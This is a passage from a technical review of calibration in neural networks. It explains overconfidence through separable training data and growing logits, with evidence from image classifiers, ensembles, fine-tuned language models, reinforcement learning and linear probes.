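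Several of their other results fit this explanation. Deeper and wider networks had a higher ECE. Dividing the logits by a single temperature lowered the ECE of one 110-layer network from 0.165 to 0.013, and when they fitted a separate multiplier for each class, the multipliers were nearly equal. The logits were therefore too large by roughly a common factor. But Bai and colleagues showed that logits can also be too large when the data are not separable.

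The weight-decay experiment comes closer to a test because weight decay directly limits how far the weights can grow. Increasing weight decay kept lowering the ECE well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. However, weight decay also changes what the network learns, and Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim causality.

Their networks were still some way from the limit where ECE equals the error rate. The design with a test error of 27% had an ECE of 0.127. The error rate was 2.0% and the ECE 0.004 on a data set of house numbers, and 3.0% and 0.009 on Reuters news articles.

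Four years later, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) reported that newer networks no longer followed the trend. It compared 180 image models from 16 families, mostly on ImageNet. Some of the most accurate models were also among the best calibrated, notably Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which do not use the convolutions of older networks. Within most families, larger models had a slightly higher ECE but a lower error rate.

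The amount of pretraining data hardly affected calibration. For one network, Minderer and colleagues increased it from 1.3 million to 300 million images, and the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 both times. Longer pretraining made models more accurate but worse calibrated, as we would expect if logits keep growing during training.

The differences between families remained after temperature scaling, so the overall size of the logits cannot explain them. Minderer and colleagues suspect the architecture. They also warn that, after temperature scaling, whether more accurate models appear better or worse calibrated can depend on the number of bins. Their study did not compare networks that fit their training labels with networks that did not, so it does not test the separability mechanism. It does show that size and accuracy alone do not make a network overconfident.

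More recent networks can instead be underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this on ImageNet for three image models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer had 81.8% and 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively.

Logits that grow without limit cannot cause underconfidence, so something must have stopped the logits of these networks from growing that way. The networks combine extensive pretraining with strong regularization, which makes it harder to fit the training labels exactly, but Hekler and colleagues did not test the two separately. On corrupted images, the networks became more confident relative to their accuracy, which offset part of the underconfidence. Temperature scaling then made calibration worse. For example, it raised EVA's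 ECE by 0.034 at the highest level of corruption.

Transformers were not better calibrated on biomedical images, despite their advantage elsewhere. Convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated on four biomedical data sets, which had between about 800 and 110,000 images each. Small data sets are easier to fit exactly, but the study compared architectures, so it does not show whether exact fitting affected the result.

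In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured calibration throughout training. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the ECE was lowest after about 60 of 200 passes through the data and then rose, while accuracy improved only a little. By the end, the ECE was 0.034 and the error rate was 0.054. This late rise in ECE agrees with the mechanism. On CIFAR-100, the ECE of the same network was 40% of its error rate, compared with 77% for a Vision Transformer. The Vision Transformer was trained without weight decay, so its logits were freer to grow, but it also differed in architecture and pretraining, so the comparison is only suggestive.

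### Ensembles of networks

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks, usually trained from different random starting weights. Whether this improves calibration depends on how confident the members are. Suppose two labels are equally common, and two members each rely on an independent clue that points to the right label 80% of the time. The members agree on 68% of inputs and are right on 94% of those. When they disagree, each label is equally likely.

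| Confidence of each member | ECE of each member | Average when they agree | ECE of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.096 |
| 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.033 |

Averaging the predictions of calibrated ensemble members gives an underconfident prediction, because the average doesn't account for the evidence in their agreement. Averaging helps when the members are overconfident, because the ensemble is more often right when they agree and its prediction is 0.5 when they disagree.

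Averaging the predictions of well-calibrated networks can make an ensemble underconfident. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) reports this for networks that forecast El Niño, and concludes that averaging worsens the expected calibration error (ECE) unless the members are overconfident, as deep networks often are. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) therefore fits one temperature for the whole ensemble instead of calibrating each member separately.

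Combining ensembles with Bayesian averaging over each member's weights does not always help. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues found that large ensembles of ordinary networks consistently outperform large ensembles of Bayesian networks on data like the training data, but the Bayesian ensembles did better on unfamiliar data (*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, 2025).

None of this tests whether separability causes the overconfidence, because averaging helps overconfident ensemble members regardless of why they are overconfident. Averaging also does not protect against overconfidence in the limit of long training. If every member's probabilities approach 0 or 1, the average stays moderate only where the members disagree.

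### Pretrained language models

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. It could in principle memorize the text, since a long passage rarely occurs twice and so has only one observed continuation. But pretraining typically uses most of the text about once, so nearly every example is new when the model learns from it.

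In the one-weight example, the ten fixed examples all agree, so every step makes the weight larger. If every step instead uses a fresh example, one in ten disagrees with the classifier. The average step then moves down the slope of the population loss, which is lowest at the correct weight of ln 9, so a weight above ln 9 shrinks on average.

Base models, which have had only pretraining, are often well calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes them as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that combining a model's answers to several paraphrases of a question barely improved calibration for the base version of Llama 2, which was already well calibrated on single paraphrases. The chat version's answers depended more on the wording, which suggests that further training had overfitted it.

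*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* finds that calibration extends to open-ended questions. If one samples many answers to a question and groups them by meaning, the share in the largest group is a good estimate of the probability that the group's answer is right. The paper attributes this to the pretraining loss being close to a local optimum, as in the theorem of Błasiok and colleagues.

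All this is expected of models that do not interpolate, but testing the explanation would require comparing models that see their text once with otherwise identical models that see it many times. In the closest experiment, by Carrell and colleagues, the ECE stayed low when the training images were fresh but not when they were repeated.

### Fine-tuning on small labelled sets

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a particular task, often with a few thousand labelled examples and several passes over them. Under these conditions, a network can fit every label. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned language models with about 8 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice science questions. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. For Llama3-8B, their settings give about 6.8 million trainable weights, thousands of times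 the number of questions in the smallest training set.

| Data set | Training questions | Llama3-8B error rate | Llama3-8B ECE | Qwen3-8B error rate | Qwen3-8B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 0.187 | 0.172 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,251 | 0.072 | 0.065 | 0.027 | 0.024 |
| SciQ | 11,679 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.037 | 0.036 |

In every case, the ECE is between 90% and 98% of the error rate, so the models must have given nearly all new questions a confidence close to 1, including those they got wrong. The linear theory predicts this limit for long training, and these models are much closer to it than the image classifiers of Guo and colleagues.

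Confidence grew during fine-tuning, but accuracy barely improved. On SciQ, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 93.0% early in fine-tuning to 93.4% at the end, while its ECE rose from 0.028 to 0.063. The size of the ECE and its rise agree closely with the mechanism, but Xie and colleagues did not compare training sets that the models could fit with ones they could not.

The remedies say more about the cause, because some of them directly remove the reward for ever larger logits. These are the results for Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge:

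| Method | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.172 | 81.3% |
| Label smoothing | 0.152 | 79.8% |
| Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already gets right | 0.130 | 80.9% |
| Distillation from two other models | 0.120 | 81.8% |
| Mixup | 0.105 | 79.6% |
| IB-EDL, which penalizes excessive evidence for an answer | 0.040 | 81.0% |
| Early-model anchor (Xie and colleagues) | 0.036 | 80.9% |

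Label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 for the labelled answer with a slightly lower one. With the paper's setting and four possible answers, the target is 0.9625, so the training loss has its minimum at finite logits. If the model had this confidence on every new question, its ECE would be 0.9625 minus its accuracy, or 0.164 on ARC-Challenge, 0.043 on ARC-Easy and 0.034 on SciQ. The measured values were 0.152, 0.038 and 0.032, so the model seems to have been about as confident on almost every new question as on the training questions whose answers it had learned.

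Limiting the logits is therefore not enough if the limit is the same for every question, and it can even make calibration worse. After label smoothing, Qwen3-8B answered 97.4% of ARC-Easy questions correctly, which is above the target probability of 0.9625, and its ECE rose from 0.024 to 0.039.

The method of Xie and colleagues sets a different limit for each question. It saves a copy of the model from early in training, or the pretrained model itself, and penalizes the new model for moving away from the copy's probabilities. If α is the strength of the penalty and q is the copy's probability for the labelled answer, the best probability for that answer becomes

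(1 + αq)/(1 + α).

With α = 0.2, this is 0.99 for a question with q = 0.95 and 0.93 for one with q = 0.6. This penalty alone lowered the ECE on ARC-Challenge to 0.075, and adding a second penalty, based on the copy's internal features, lowered it to 0.036. With a copy from late in training, the ECE was 0.097. IB-EDL's ECE was almost as low as the anchor's, but when each bin held the same number of questions, its error was 0.100, against 0.042 for the anchor. The comparison did not include temperature scaling.

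Another approach is to restrain the weights themselves. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) compares training with and without a prior on how large the LoRA weights are likely to be, which works like a weight penalty. The model trained without the prior was overconfident. Training with it sharply lowered the ECE and brought the reliability diagram close to the diagonal. Because the prior is the main difference between the two models, this is close to a direct test of whether unrestrained weights cause the overconfidence. As with weight decay, though, the prior may also change which answers the model learns.

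Averaging over plausible weights after training can work too. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) fine-tuned Llama2-7B on three question sets and then applied the Laplace approximation:

| Data set | Passes over the data | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 3 | 0.148 | 0.059 |
| ARC-Easy | 5 | 0.133 | 0.063 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7 | 0.286 | 0.075 |

In the last two rows, the error grows with the number of passes, but the data sets also differ, so the table does not isolate the effect of training length. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that models were most prone to overconfidence after fine-tuning on the smallest of its six benchmarks, which is consistent with the mechanism. Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation both reduced ECE on that benchmark, but the paper's own method, which learns a distribution over the weights during training, reduced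 it more.

Other results fit this explanation less well. More data should make exact fitting harder, and so improve calibration more steadily than it did in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), which fine-tuned a classifier on growing shares of a data set. ECE was highest (0.096) with 10% of the examples and lowest (0.041) with 20%. With all of them, the classifier's average confidence was still 0.066 above its accuracy. However, the differences were about as large as those between repeated runs, and the training procedure included a temperature fitted to as few as 14 examples.

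Training fewer weights does not consistently improve calibration. *HypeLoRA* (2026) compared LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, with training all the weights of RoBERTa-large, an older language model. LoRA was better calibrated on two tasks and full fine-tuning on two others. Both methods may have enough trainable weights to fit the training labels, in which case separability would not predict a difference in calibration.

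*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests a cause of overconfidence besides the size of the training set. It kept the amount of data fixed and varied how much of the material the model already knew. Familiar material produced overconfidence, while new material led to better calibration. The two causes may be linked, because a model that already answers most training questions correctly has little to learn about the answers, so from the start it can lower its loss mainly by increasing its logits.

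Fine-tuning can also change which answers a model is most confident about. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how well confidence scores separate good answers from bad ones after each of ten fine-tuning passes. This measure, which equals 1 for perfect separation, fell by up to 0.29 from one pass to the next. Multiplying all the scores by the same factor would not change their order, so growing logits alone cannot explain these drops.

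### Reinforcement learning

Chat and reasoning models usually undergo reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of minimizing log loss on fixed labels. A reward that depends only on whether the answer is correct does not favor accurate confidence reports. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that such training increased overconfidence on mathematical problems, although the models already had an ECE above 0.3. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence from the reward. If an answer is correct with probability p, stating a confidence of p then maximizes the expected reward, which is p − p(1 − p) = p², so answers that are more likely to be correct still earn more. This improved calibration where ordinary reinforcement learning harmed it, with little loss of accuracy. These findings concern the choice of reward, not separability.

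### Linear probes

The linear theory applies most directly to linear probes, since a logistic probe is a logistic regression whose features are a language model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per layer for each token. By Cover's count, a probe on one layer could separate about 8,000 examples even with random labels, provided the activations have no special alignments. Many probes are trained on far fewer examples. *RAPTOR* reports that labelled activations are often nearly separable in practice. This supports the first half of the mechanism, separation, but *RAPTOR* did not measure calibration.

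*RAPTOR* tested another part of the high-dimensional theory on real activations. The theory for normally distributed inputs implies that accuracy depends on the number of examples per dimension. Across 12 settings, a predictor based on this theory had a median rank correlation of 0.86 with the measured accuracies at different sample sizes. *RAPTOR* chooses its weight penalty by accuracy, which Clarté and colleagues found usually leaves a classifier more overconfident than choosing it by log loss.

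The length of a probe's weights also affects steering, in which researchers add the probe's direction to a language model's activations until the probe's output reaches a target probability. To move from 0.5 to 0.9999, the logit has to rise by 9.2. The required change in the activations is 9.2 divided by the length of the weights, so a probe with weights three times as long needs only a third of the change. With an overconfident probe, the intervention would therefore stop too early.

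Calibration varies widely between probes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to tell correct medical statements from incorrect ones. The probes ranked correct statements above incorrect ones well, but their average ECE was 0.341 across 16 combinations of language model and writing style. Platt scaling reduced the average to 0.135. Isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted the small calibration set. Separable training data could explain errors of this size, but so could differences between the training and test texts.

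By contrast, *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports an ECE of at most 0.010 on four kinds of text. The two results need not conflict. The ECE approaches the error rate when probabilities are extreme, so a probe that almost never errs has a low ECE even if its weight vector is far too long. A low ECE on an easy task is therefore weak evidence against the mechanism.

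*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on 600 examples to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Logistic regression probes were better calibrated than small neural networks in every domain, and the paper attributes the networks' higher calibration error to overfitting. With so few examples, the training data were probably separable, but standard logistic regression software penalizes large weights by default, which may be why the logistic regression probes did well.

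*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) avoids the problem by training probes with squared error instead of log loss. The probes estimate how likely a language model is to be right when it judges other models' answers. On tasks with objectively correct answers, they were better calibrated than every alternative tested. Squared error has a minimum at finite weights even on separable data, so the linear theory would predict this success. But none of the alternatives was a probe trained on log loss, so the result does not show that the choice of loss made the difference. A direct test would train probes with each loss on the same activations, vary the number of examples across the separability threshold, and compare calibration on new inputs.
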